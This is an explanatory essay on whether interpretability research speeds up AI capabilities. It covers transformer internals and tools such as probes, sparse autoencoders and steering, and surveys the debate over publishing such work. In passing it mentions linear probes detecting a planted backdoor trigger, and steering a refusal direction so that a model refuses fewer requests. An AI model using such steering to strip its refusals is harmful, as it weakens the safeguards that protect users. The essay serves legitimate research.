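# Does interpretability research make AI models more capable?

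## How researchers look inside a language model, and what counts as a capability gain

Interpretability is the study of a model's weights and activations to explain or predict its behaviour. The weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and keeps afterwards, and the activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Developers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the computations that the model learns, and mostly they do not know what those computations are. Many interpretability researchers hope that finding out will make AI safer, for example by exposing deception that a model's answers do not reveal. But engineers have also used some of the field's findings to make models cheaper, faster or more accurate, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. To follow the disagreement, it helps to know roughly what happens inside a language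 model, where the costs of running one arise, and what people mean by "interpretability".

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer is a type of neural network, introduced in 2017, that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The capital of France is", it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. The model makes this prediction at the position of the last token, "is".

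The model first looks up the vector for "is" in a table that has one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In a mid-sized model, this vector might be a list of 4,096 numbers. At this point, the vector contains no information about France.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which has an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

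h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that the blocks have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain that this additive structure makes transformers unusually easy to take apart, because a researcher can split an output into the contributions of single components. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step, normalisation, which makes the split approximate.)

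Attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. An attention block contains many attention heads, and each one copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, weighted by relevance. To do so, a head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query, q, and multiplies the vectors of all tokens so far by two other matrices to get a key, k, and a value, v, for each. The weight on an earlier token s is

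a(s) = softmax(q · k(s) / √d_head)

where d_head is the length of the query, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The head then sums the values with these weights, and a last matrix converts the sum into an update to the residual stream. In the example, some head may give "France" a large weight and so bring information about the country to the position of "is". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, separate the matrices that determine where a head attends from those that determine what it passes on, and researchers use this split to sort heads by job. Induction heads, for instance, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. And since the weights must add up to one, a head with nothing relevant to copy still has to put its attention somewhere, often on the first token, which then acts as an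 "attention sink".

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that gives it more entries, often four times as many, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original number of entries. Many researchers think of these blocks as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second adds information associated with it. For example, a block in the middle of the stack may detect "capital" together with "France" and add a direction that makes "Paris" more likely.

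After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix called the unembedding, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Processing each token takes a fixed amount of computation plus an amount that grows with the length of the preceding text. The fixed part comes from applying every layer's weights to the token. In the classic design, with vectors of length d and a fourfold expansion in the feed-forward block, each layer has about 4d² attention weights and 8d² feed-forward weights. The growing part comes from attention, which compares each new query with the key of every earlier token, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons in total.

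Systems store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that they don't have to recompute them for every new token. This saves computation but uses memory. In a model with 32 layers and d = 4,096 that uses two bytes per number, the layers hold about 6.4 billion weights, or 13 gigabytes. Each token adds 2 × 32 × 4,096 numbers to the cache, about half a megabyte, so at roughly 25,000 tokens the cache is as large as the weights. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. The chip also has to reread that cache for every new token, which slows down long conversations.

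Designers have worked to reduce these costs for years, with or without help from interpretability. In grouped-query attention, which Meta used in Llama 3, several heads share one set of keys and values. If the model above had 8 sets per layer instead of 32, its cache would be a quarter of the size. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of the keys and values instead. Mixture-of-experts models cut the fixed part of the cost by sending each token through only some of the feed-forward weights. The financial value of a finding about model internals depends largely on whether it can reduce one of these costs further.

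### The main tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as the tense of a sentence or whether a statement is true. In the simplest case it computes g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2024 on a model with a planted backdoor, in which linear probes detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A powerful enough probe may also succeed by memorising noise, so careful researchers train another on random labels and compare the results.

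The logit lens applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations. In a 12-layer model, for example, it might compute W_U h after layer 6, where h is the activation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. This gives a rough estimate of what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Predictions tend to be spread over many candidates in early layers and to narrow in later ones. The estimate can be misleading because intermediate layers need not store information in the format that the output layer uses. A later variant, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer.

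Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) deal with a different problem. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because models pack more concepts into their activations than there are neurons. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sparse sum of learned directions. It computes a longer vector of feature strengths, z = σ(W_in h + b_in), where σ is a nonlinear function that sets many entries to zero, and rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_out z. Training minimises

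‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, the sum of the absolute values in z, pushes most features to zero, and λ sets how strongly. With 4,096 numbers in h and an expansion factor of 8, the SAE has 32,768 features, of which perhaps a few dozen are active at once. Many correspond to recognisable concepts. But the reconstruction is imperfect, training with another random seed can give partly different features, and some features may play no causal role in the model.

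Ablation directly tests whether a component has a causal role. The researcher switches the component off, by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measures how much worse the model does. Activation patching is a finer version that replaces the component's output with its output from a run on a different input, which shows what specific information the component carried. If the change has no effect, the component may be useless, or another one may do the same job. Ablation is very similar to pruning, which removes weights, heads or layers so that a model takes less compute to run. The main difference is that researchers restore an ablated component after the test.

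Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs:

h ← h + αd

Here d is a direction and α sets the strength. A common way to find d is to average the activations on prompts that produce a behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that do not. Researchers have found a direction for refusal this way, and they can make a model refuse more requests by adding it or fewer by removing it. This needs no retraining and almost no extra compute, but a direction that works on one model or task may fail on another.

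### What counts as a capability gain

A capability externality is an improvement in what AI can do, or in its cost, that results from research done for another purpose. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and argue that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. They provide a questionnaire that researchers can use to look for capability externalities in their own papers. The general capabilities it covers include reasoning, planning, efficiency, scalability and data compression.

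*Representation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on reading and steering internal representations, argues that its work does not improve general capabilities "in any broad way" because it leaves the underlying model fixed and only nudges its behaviour. That fairly describes a single steering vector, but it seems too lenient as a general test of capability gains. A method that discards half of the KV cache also leaves every weight unchanged, yet it greatly reduces memory use.

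Capability gains can be grouped by what improves. The simplest kind is the same performance for less compute. A developer prunes heads, stores the weights with fewer bits (quantisation) or shrinks the cache, then checks that quality hasn't dropped. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token in predicting text, where lower is better. If compression raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.05, perplexity rises from 7.39 to 7.77, which is about 5% worse. Whether that still counts as the same performance is a judgement call, and an average over ordinary text can hide serious damage to one skill, such as arithmetic.

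Interpretability can also get better performance from the same model, for instance if steering raises its score on a reasoning test. But a better prompt or a little extra training might have raised the score as much, in which case interpretability contributed little, even if the improvement is real. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask other interpretability researchers to compare their methods with ones that don't use interpretability.

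Interpretability can also improve the design of the next model, when a finding about attention heads or layers leads to a change in architecture or training. This gain is the hardest to trace and potentially the largest, because every later model that adopts the design benefits, whereas a steering vector usually serves one model. The categories overlap, since a company that halves the cost of running a model can spend the savings on a larger one.

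### Narrow and broad interpretability

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, groups of components that together carry out a computation, from the saliency maps then popular in computer vision, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier. The term soon spread to research on language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the insides of such models since about 2016, using probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons, and they had their own workshops and vocabulary. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the confusion that followed and find that people now use "mechanistic" for research that identifies causal mechanisms, for any research on a model's internals, for any work from a particular community with roots in AI safety,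 and for interpretability as a whole.

Two senses of "interpretability" are enough to discuss its effect on capabilities. In the narrow sense, it means mechanistic work, which tries to identify the steps by which a network computes its outputs, often for safety reasons. In the broad sense, it means any analysis of a model's internals, including when an engineer plots attention weights to make a product faster.

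Specialists disagree about what the narrow sense covers. Barez and colleagues require a study to examine the model's internals and intervene on them to support a causal claim, so probing alone does not qualify. Zhang and colleagues also describe their survey as one of mechanistic interpretability, but they include probing among the methods. They collect more than 200 papers and group the applications under alignment, capability and efficiency. Someone who counts capability gains in that collection will probably find more than someone who applies the stricter rule, even if they agree on which results are gains.

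In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two leading NLP conferences, surveyed 138 people in the field and annotated 556 papers by hand. They conclude that NLP researchers build on interpretability and analysis work and consider it important for progress. This is good evidence that the broad field has influence. It is much weaker evidence about the narrower field that studies models' internals, because the study covers all analysis of the "behavior or inner workings" of NLP systems, and some of that work never looks inside a model. A citation also does not amount to a gain in capability.

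The researchers' purpose also affects what counts as an externality. If a team studies its own model's attention patterns to make the model faster, and succeeds, then interpretability in the broad sense has improved capabilities, but there is no externality because speed was the goal. Whether looking inside models helps people improve them is therefore a separate question from whether safety research speeds up AI, and the answer could easily be "yes" to the first and "hardly" to the second. Even the narrow field is not purely about safety. In their review, Sharkey and 28 colleagues include faster inference and better training among the possible uses of their own work.

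### How much a finding contributed

When a paper presents a more efficient model and cites an interpretability result, the citation alone doesn't show what the result contributed. The link is strongest if the finding prompted the improvement, meaning that people tried the change because of it and probably would not have tried it at that time otherwise. A weaker link is that the finding guided the design. For example, engineers may have already wanted a smaller cache and used knowledge of what the attention heads do to choose which entries to keep. Or the finding may only have explained the improvement afterwards, when trial and error had already produced a method that worked and later analysis showed why.

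One can tell these apart by looking at dates, what the builders say about where the idea came from, and whether a simpler method that ignores the finding works equally well. None of this is conclusive. Papers tend to present ideas in a logical order, which may not be the order in which anyone had them, and companies often don't explain their design choices. An explanation that comes too late to have contributed to one model can still guide the design of its successor, so the same finding may get a different grade for each model.

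## The case that the side effects on capability are small

Researchers who think interpretability does little for capabilities made much of their case in 2022 and 2023, on LessWrong and related AI safety forums. They generally grant that understanding a model could help someone improve it, but argue that this has rarely happened and that slowing or hiding the research would do more harm than good. Some of their five main arguments depend on how little interpretability could do in 2023, while others would apply even if researchers understood models well.

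### The track record

In May 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted *Request*, which asks people to stop deliberately pushing the frontier of AI capabilities but exempts safety researchers who occasionally advance it as an unwanted by-product. One commenter objected that safety and capabilities research are "highly entangled", and gave debugging as an example. Graphics programmers have detailed tools for analysing their pipelines, the commenter argued, and people who build neural networks could progress much faster with similar ones. Another commenter wrote that transparency (a common name for interpretability at the time) had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", and asked for a single substantial state-of-the-art advance that it had decisively influenced.

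Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the questionnaire on capability externalities, holds the same view. Posting as Dan H, he wrote that "so far, transparency hasn't affected general capabilities", and took this as evidence that the research advances safety more than AI in general. The argument is that if interpretability were an important source of capability gains, someone should be able to name a leading model that owes a large improvement to it. Nobody could do so convincingly in 2023, so it probably wasn't an important source.

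This argument is appealing partly because people can check it. The commenter who asked for an example proposed that whenever researchers test a safety method, they measure both its safety benefit, such as how well it detects trojans (hidden triggers planted in a model), and its effect on capability, such as whether accuracy on ordinary tasks changes. This works well for a method applied to a model, but less well for a finding that gives another team an idea for its next architecture, because the gain then appears in a different model, perhaps years later, and the original paper's measurements would miss it.

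To meet the challenge, an advance must also be substantial and state-of-the-art, and interpretability must have decisively influenced it. A finding that helped engineers choose which parts of a cache to keep would probably fail that test, even if the saving was large. Another statement of the view from the same period covered only accuracy, but Hendrycks's own questionnaire also counts efficiency as a general capability.

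One reply in the thread offered a counterexample, Hyena, a replacement for attention whose designers cited Anthropic's work on induction heads. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, poses a broader challenge. It argues that sustained study of attention, including attention sinks and unusually large activation values, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". The essay concedes that much of this analysis was ad hoc and relied on intuition and trial and error, but still counts it as interpretability. This is the broad sense of the word, so the essay weakens the track-record argument only if that argument is meant to cover all study of model internals.

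Interpretability could also speed up AI progress by increasing sales, an effect that a search for better models would miss. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. If interpretability fixed this, AI companies could sell more without their models getting any smarter, and could spend the money on computing power. Defenders of interpretability's track record reply that commercial value isn't the same as general capability, and that its effect on the pace of AI is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. The distinction seems right, but the size of the effect is a guess, and it would presumably grow if interpretability became good enough for banks or hospitals to rely on.

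Of the five arguments, this one depends most on when it was made. Anthropic published its study of induction heads in 2022, so designers had had little more than a year to use it by then. A field that cannot yet explain much of what a model does will also have few side effects on capability, whether or not the knowledge it seeks is dangerous.

### Whether the gains last

Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher who wrote a post with Marius Hobbhahn on whether to publish such work, accepted that interpretability had inspired new designs but doubted that they would last. He was discussing H3, a language model design from December 2022 whose creators cited the induction heads research. H3 relies largely on a state space model, which carries a fixed-size state forward instead of rereading all earlier tokens. Chan replied that other authors had credited interpretability for capability advances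 before, and that as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted with scaling.

His explanation was the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 term for a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Then computing gets cheaper, and a more general method that uses the extra computation for search or learning overtakes it. For example, chess programs that relied on massive search beat those built around human knowledge of the game. Something similar could happen to a circuit that an interpretability researcher finds in a small transformer. Building the circuit into a new architecture might improve results at that size. But a much larger transformer may learn the same circuit, or a better one, from its data, and then the built-in version doesn't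 help and might even get in the way.

The argument is that interpretability inspires designs with extra structure, and extra structure rarely helps at scale, so these designs rarely improve the largest models. But attention is an exception, and the discussion produced several others: residual connections, layer normalisation and better ways of encoding each token's position in the text. Current language models depend on these. If interpretability inspired just one idea that important, it would outweigh a long list of failures.

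Chan himself made a version of this point, writing that because so few capability advances stick, each case provides very little evidence, while a single success could have a very large effect. Suppose, for example, that ten designs inspired by interpretability have all failed to last. If each had a 1% chance of lasting, ten failures in a row would happen about 90% of the time. If each had a 5% chance, they would still happen about 60% of the time. The ten failures therefore favour the 1% figure by only 1.5 to 1, even though a 5% chance would produce five times as many successes on average.

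Then Chan partly changed his mind. Mamba, a state space model from December 2023, learned roughly as much as a strong transformer from the same amount of training compute, and ran much more efficiently. Its creators had also used induction heads to test what their design could do. Chan still thought that interpretability deserved little of the "Shapley" credit. (The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit for a joint result according to how much each contributor adds, averaged over all the orders in which they could have joined.) He pointed out that studying how models handle toy tasks was an old idea, and that Mamba's creators hadn't used the specific measurements from the induction heads paper. But he called this line of work the strongest argument that mechanistic interpretability has concrete side effects on capabilities. He and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher,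 had earlier argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, and Chan wrote that this argument felt "substantially weaker now".

This concession is significant because Chan had offered persistence at scale as the test, and Mamba came much closer to passing it than the earlier designs had. The remaining claim, about how much credit interpretability deserves, is harder to settle. Another commenter could easily imagine state space models getting as far without any mechanistic interpretability, and thought that shallower analysis of models had helped capabilities more directly, especially inference speed.

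The bitter lesson doesn't depend on how good interpretability was in 2023, so this argument could also apply to a mature science. But it covers only one way interpretability might help, which is by suggesting structure for people to build into models. It hardly applies to findings that let engineers remove structure, as in pruning, or to diagnostic tools that show why a training run is going badly. A mature science might also predict which structures will still help at a larger scale, in which case the low success rate of the past would be a poor guide.

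### A small field next to a large one

The people trying to improve AI directly far outnumber those studying its internals, and they already have more ideas than they can test. Progress also depends on computing power, which interpretability does not supply. One more idea from interpretability should therefore make little difference to the overall pace of progress.

One participant in the forum debates estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about capability externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and compute is a bottleneck. These figures are guesses, as the participant said, but they are consistent with each other. The 3% figure implies that the speed of progress grows roughly as the number of researchers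 to the power 0.31, since 1.10^0.31 ≈ 1.03. If the by-products of safety research contribute a tenth as much to capabilities, per person, as deliberate capability research, the safety researchers would count as 1% more capability researchers and speed up progress by about 0.3%. Even the full 1% would bring forward an advance that is five years away by only about 18 days. Interpretability is only part of safety research, so its share would be smaller still.

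Opponents argue from the same imbalance that the side effects could be large. Anyone can read a published finding, and most of the people able to use it want to make AI more capable, which is easier than making it safe. On this view, a small field can have a large effect on capability because thousands of engineers are ready to use whatever it discovers.

A good reply is that a problem may be easy because it has many solutions. If engineers can already improve models in a hundred ways, one more helps them little, whereas safety researchers who have no adequate method could benefit enormously from their first. The disagreement then depends on whether interpretability produces ideas that capability researchers would soon have found anyway. This seems likely for most findings. A deep account of how networks learn might be an exception, and we can learn almost nothing about exceptional results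 from an estimate based on average researchers.

The argument would still hold if interpretability tools improved, as long as their results remained replaceable. But it depends on interpretability being a small field relative to capability research, so it would no longer apply if interpretability research grew a hundredfold while capability research stayed the same size.

### Research that aims at something else

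Improving a state-of-the-art model is difficult, and many skilled people who work on it full time fail. People working on something else should succeed even less often. One commenter applied this argument to interpretability, mathematical proofs about machine learning, and statistical learning theory, and saw no reason to treat interpretability as especially dangerous. If a researcher has specific reasons to think a result will advance capabilities, it may be right to withhold it, but that is true in any field.

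Attempts to build more interpretable networks offer some evidence that the side effects are small. Methods that force a model to keep concepts separate, split it into modules or pass information through a narrow bottleneck tend to make it perform worse. An exception is SoLU, an activation function that Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret, which almost preserves performance without improving it. Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish safety from general capabilities, and a researcher can use that distinction to choose a goal such as detecting trojans, where success need not make the model better at anything else.

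A project's aim is a better guide to what it will produce this year than to what others will later do with a basic discovery. The physicists who discovered nuclear fission, for example, were not trying to make a weapon. Much mechanistic interpretability research also looks for basic discoveries.

Researchers' aims can also change. In 2023, Nanda wrote that the choice of research mattered more than publication norms. He wanted a field that prized scientific understanding, and said he would be sad to see one where the high-status work was making models better. The argument from aim stops applying to researchers to the extent that they pursue the efficiency uses that Sharkey and colleagues list. For other researchers, it should still hold in a mature science, but with less force, because engineers would have more findings to use.

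### The cost of secrecy

Soares wanted research on how AI systems work to take place within a network of people who promise not to use their insights to advance frontier AI capabilities. He had raised the underlying worry in an earlier post titled *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Several people replied that secrecy would do more damage than it prevented.

A pseudonymous commenter, who gave the most detailed reply, saw interpretability as a technology, and thought Soares's side saw it as a theory that a few brilliant people might complete in private. Cars and guns became good through thousands of small changes by people who used them. The software libraries that researchers use to train neural networks improved the same way, as users complained, fixed a line of documentation or rewrote a whole component. The commenter expected interpretability tools to improve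 this way too. On this view, if safety depends on good tools, and good tools depend on wide use, then keeping them within a small circle makes AI less safe.

The commenter wrote that open tools would "probably" make AI more capable, but thought the trade worthwhile. They imagined a world five years from now in which interpretability tools have put capabilities six months further ahead, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does. They preferred this to a world with neither the speed-up nor the tools. Six months in five years is a speed-up of about 10%, at least ten times the estimate for all safety research together. The argument is that the side effects are worth accepting even if they are not small, so a person could believe it while rejecting the other four.

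Nanda argued for openness because he thought that a thriving academic field would be extremely valuable, that serious barriers to sharing work would be toxic to it, and that this outweighed some side effects on capability. He also thought newcomers worried far too much, since a first project was highly unlikely to have any effect, good or bad. A university researcher argued that colleagues were going to publish something anyway, so it would be an improvement if they moved from ordinary machine learning to interpretability, even to the parts most useful for capabilities.

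These benefits are largest while a field is young and its tools are poor. One commenter asked what a researcher should do with a tool that explained an entire network, circuit by circuit, in terms people could easily understand. A firm defender of publishing replied that this case was unclear, because the main reason to publish was to speed up interpretability research, and little of that research would be left to do once such a tool existed.

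## The case that understanding models makes them more capable

A tool that explained an entire network would help researchers check whether a model was deceiving its users. It would probably also help engineers find where the model wasted computation and which skills it had learned badly. For this reason, some people who worry about losing control of advanced AI want researchers to keep some of their findings private. Others think improving models is a good use of interpretability, and mainly wish it happened more often.

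### Soares's argument for closing some of the research

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares called interpretability some of the best research that many people could do step by step, but argued that not all of it should stay public indefinitely.

In April 2023, Soares argued that a better understanding of AI systems could plausibly help people build better ones. He guessed that the field wasn't yet close to insights that would help significantly. But he expected that if it became successful enough to matter for safety, it would find serious capability improvements before it had made AI safe, so researchers would need to start working privately before then.

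If Soares is right, the small number of capability gains so far should offer little reassurance, because he also expected few gains while the field was weak. But his argument leaves it unclear when researchers should stop sharing their work. Waiting for the first large side effect would be too late, but stopping early would lose the outside help that the field needs to grow. Soares acknowledged these drawbacks and left researchers to weigh the trade-off. He also thought it much more important to keep direct capability research private, and said that he mainly wanted people to be able to argue that a trade-off exists at all.

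A commenter suggested another reason the past may be a poor guide. Apart from larger scale, most advances seemed to have come from engineers trying architecture changes and keeping the ones that worked. As models grow, each trial costs more, so engineers have more reason to look for ideas elsewhere, and interpretability is an obvious place to look. This seems partly right, though engineers can still test many ideas cheaply on small models.

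### A single tech tree

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed the same trade-off in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). One commenter on their post argued that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and capability are "all one tech tree". In strategy games, a tech tree shows which inventions unlock others. The commenter thought the same discoveries lead to both powerful AI and aligned AI, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide neatly into a part for bombs and a part for reactors.

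The commenter's example was a tool that explained AlphaGo, the neural network system that beat the best human Go players, so clearly that a programmer could rewrite its algorithm by hand and no longer need the network. The commenter expected such a tool to have large effects on capability, and thought alignment required about this level of understanding. On this view, tools that can't do anything like this are safe to publish but don't help much with alignment either. A few insights might help alignment slightly more than capability, or the reverse, but nobody could tell which until years after publication.

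Lucius Bushnaq, one of several researchers quoted by Hobbhahn and Chan, gave a reason to expect large gains. He argued that people found current architectures "mostly through not-very-educated guesswork", so it would be surprising if these were close to the best that the available hardware and data allow. Someone who understood language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) by hand would probably see many ways to improve them.

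The argument is plausible for a deep theory of how networks work, but less so for interpretability successes in general. Researchers have worked out in detail how some tiny networks do arithmetic, but computers could already do arithmetic. Neel Nanda, who did some of this research, would be "pretty surprised" if it directly helped capabilities. A probe that detects a planted backdoor also does little to make a model smarter. But an interpretability tool can have more than one use. Goodfire's *Intentional design* (2026), for example, sets out the interpretability company's plan to guide what models learn during training.

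Nanda and the commenter agreed that the benefits to alignment and capability tend to rise together, but disagreed about whether they are about equal. Nanda expected that if researchers came to really understand AI systems, this would help with both, but he still thought it far better on balance than most capability research.

### H3 as a first example

The worry about side effects was mostly theoretical at first. In September 2023, Magdalena Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented the language model design H3 as a real example. In ordinary attention, computation grows as n², where n is the length of the text, but in H3's state space layers it grows roughly as n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, n² increases by a factor of 10,000 and n log n by a factor of about 167.

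The induction heads study had inspired H3's creators' analysis of a recall task, in which a model must find information from earlier in a sequence. Wache didn't expect H3, or Hyena, which builds on it, to bring powerful AI much sooner, and she didn't expect this type of architecture to become the state of the art. She took H3 as evidence for the general claim that understanding systems better can improve their capabilities as well as their safety. That seems fair, since one modest example is enough to show that this can happen, though not how often the improvements are important. Chan replied that earlier advances of this kind had not lasted in the best models, which is a point about their importance.

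Wache thought that capability externalities were a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. She suggested learning from military research, where people share results without making them public, and noted that interpretability researchers would find this easier because no adversary is trying very hard to get their results. But she also thought that interpretability was probably crucial for alignment and that secrecy had very serious drawbacks, and she remained undecided.

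By the next year, the worry had appeared in the academic literature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) write that interpretability had historically had little impact on capabilities, but they list some recent exceptions. Besides designs inspired by induction heads, they mention efficiency gains inspired by the logit lens, and discoveries about scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters and data. The last example is doubtful because researchers can fit a scaling law by measuring the losses of many models without looking inside any of them, which isn't interpretability even in the broad sense.

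### Who uses a finding first

A finding that could help safety and capability research equally may still mostly help capability research. One commenter on Wache's post expected capability researchers to exploit most findings first, because their field is larger and its problems are easier. James Payor, commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, described a pattern in which people gain some understanding of their networks, then someone uses it to design a better architecture or scale up, which produces a more complicated network that they understand less well.

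The commenter on Wache's post also challenged the track-record argument. Interpretability may have produced almost no lasting capability gains, the commenter argued, but it had produced just as few lasting gains in alignment. The commenter added, without giving a count, that far more papers had tried to use it for capabilities than for alignment. Others replied with alignment techniques the comment had missed, including one that steers models towards truthful answers.

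A rough calculation supports the reply that one more method helps engineers little when they already have many. If each idea independently has a 10% chance of solving a problem, engineers with 50 ideas already have a 99.5% chance that at least one works, and another idea adds only about 0.05 percentage points. For safety researchers with no ideas, a first one raises the chance from 0% to 10%.

This reply works best when the methods are alternatives, but many capability gains can be combined. A change that makes a model 5% cheaper to run may still save about 5% after engineers have made 50 other improvements, although some savings overlap, as when two methods discard the same entries from a cache. The reply is therefore stronger for a problem that needs solving only once than for the cost of running a model, which engineers can keep reducing.

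The kind of research people choose may also matter. The same commenter blamed the imbalance on exploratory studies, such as Anthropic's research on transformers, which try to understand a model in general and so mostly find things that are easy to use. The commenter recommended studying what models value, because results about values are more likely to help alignment. Someone replied that targeted research is probably more efficient for the problem it targets, but exploratory research is more likely to help with problems nobody has thought of yet. Narrowing the field therefore has a serious drawback for someone who fears unknown failures in future AI systems.

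### Influence without a citation

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), a short LessWrong post, warns that AI companies will use interpretability tools and knowledge to build better products. In the comments, the researcher Leo Gao replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. Gao added that a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique is any good.

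Another participant was ready to bet against this, arguing that Chris Olah's articles had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks and had probably improved many of their decisions about capabilities. The participant compared the articles to a popular linear algebra textbook, which surely helped many machine learning researchers although nobody could name the advances it caused. Gao's impression was that the most important intuitions came from elsewhere.

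Two commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post discussed testing part of this by asking good machine learning engineers what others should read to become better at the job. One offered an even bet that no interpretability article by Olah would be among the ten most recommended works. The other would take the opposite side only at odds of 2 to 1. Such a survey would show what engineers find useful, but not how much faster it made them. This kind of general influence is a reason to be less certain that the side effects are small, but it is hard to estimate their size from it.

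### Why others want more capability gains

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Stanford researcher Christopher Potts defends the field against people who think it has achieved too little. His list of improvements begins in 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to visualize what the layers of an image classifier respond to. They used it to find flaws in the first layers of the leading network of the time, which they fixed with smaller filters placed closer together. Potts credits the method with leading to a state-of-the-art classifier.

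He also says induction heads led to better state space models, including H3 and a later design called BASED. His other examples are register tokens and methods for steering language models that came from causal analysis of their internals. Register tokens are extra tokens that give an image model a place to store information about the whole picture. He says one could create "a very long list" of such examples.

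Potts also responds to the bitter lesson by arguing that interpretability doesn't have to produce specialised designs. Early transformers encoded each token's absolute position in the text, and researchers found the limits of this approach partly by studying what the models had learned. They then developed encodings that worked better on long texts and helped make today's context windows possible. According to Potts, scale alone would not have fixed the old encodings. If Potts is right, understanding models can remove an obstacle to scaling, and the benefit should increase as models grow.

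Potts wants interpretability researchers to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models and to diversify away from safety, where he doubts the field has achieved much. To encourage them, he lists subjects that people once considered irrelevant, including theoretical physics "until the atomic bomb", though that example is also a warning for people who worry about side effects.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) develop the welcoming view further in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want the field to judge findings partly by whether they change what people do. They cite a 2025 robotics project that traced which training demonstrations harmed a robot's performance, and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. They also hope that understanding models will narrow down which architecture changes are worth trying, which would save labour and compute and could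 speed up progress. They mention the concern that performance gains are a dual-use problem, and reply that the field should aim for both safety and performance.

That is a statement of goals and doesn't show that the combination is safe. Orgad and colleagues are more cautious, writing that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats other methods with little extra effort, and that prompting and fine-tuning often steer language models better. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

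Barez, the second author of that paper, is also the first author of a 2026 survey that discusses the risks of interpretability. Its categories are false confidence in a model's safety, tools that fail in deployment, malicious use, and resources taken from other safety research. Faster capability progress is not among them. Barez and colleagues recommend caution about publishing details that would help attackers, but they don't think dual use justifies restricting interpretability research itself.

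People who worry that interpretability makes models more capable and people who welcome it both have reasons to make the effect sound large. The first group wants researchers to take a danger seriously before it arrives, and the second wants colleagues to join a field that many of them dismiss. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation, and the examples they both cite, such as H3, are worth checking.

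### Deciding case by case

Hobbhahn and Chan don't think there is a general answer to whether researchers should publish. The decision depends mainly on how much a finding would help alignment compared with how much it would help capabilities. They describe three ways in which interpretability might do the latter:

- An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it better. They knew of no case in 2023, and three years later Zhang and colleagues still found that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.
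- A finding might motivate capability research. They had two examples, both recent papers whose authors confirmed that the induction heads study was a core motivation.
- Interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development. If an engineer can check whether a model has learned a particular concept, it may take fewer attempts to fine-tune it successfully.

Hobbhahn and Chan consider fundamental insights the riskiest kind of finding, because they can lead to major changes in architecture or training. Detection methods such as probes seem less risky, and finding one more circuit of a known kind carries very little risk. They recommend showing work with high capability potential to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely. A middle option is to post on a forum where many readers care about alignment. This reaches fewer people than a preprint or a conference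 paper, though a post can still go viral, as one of Nanda's did.

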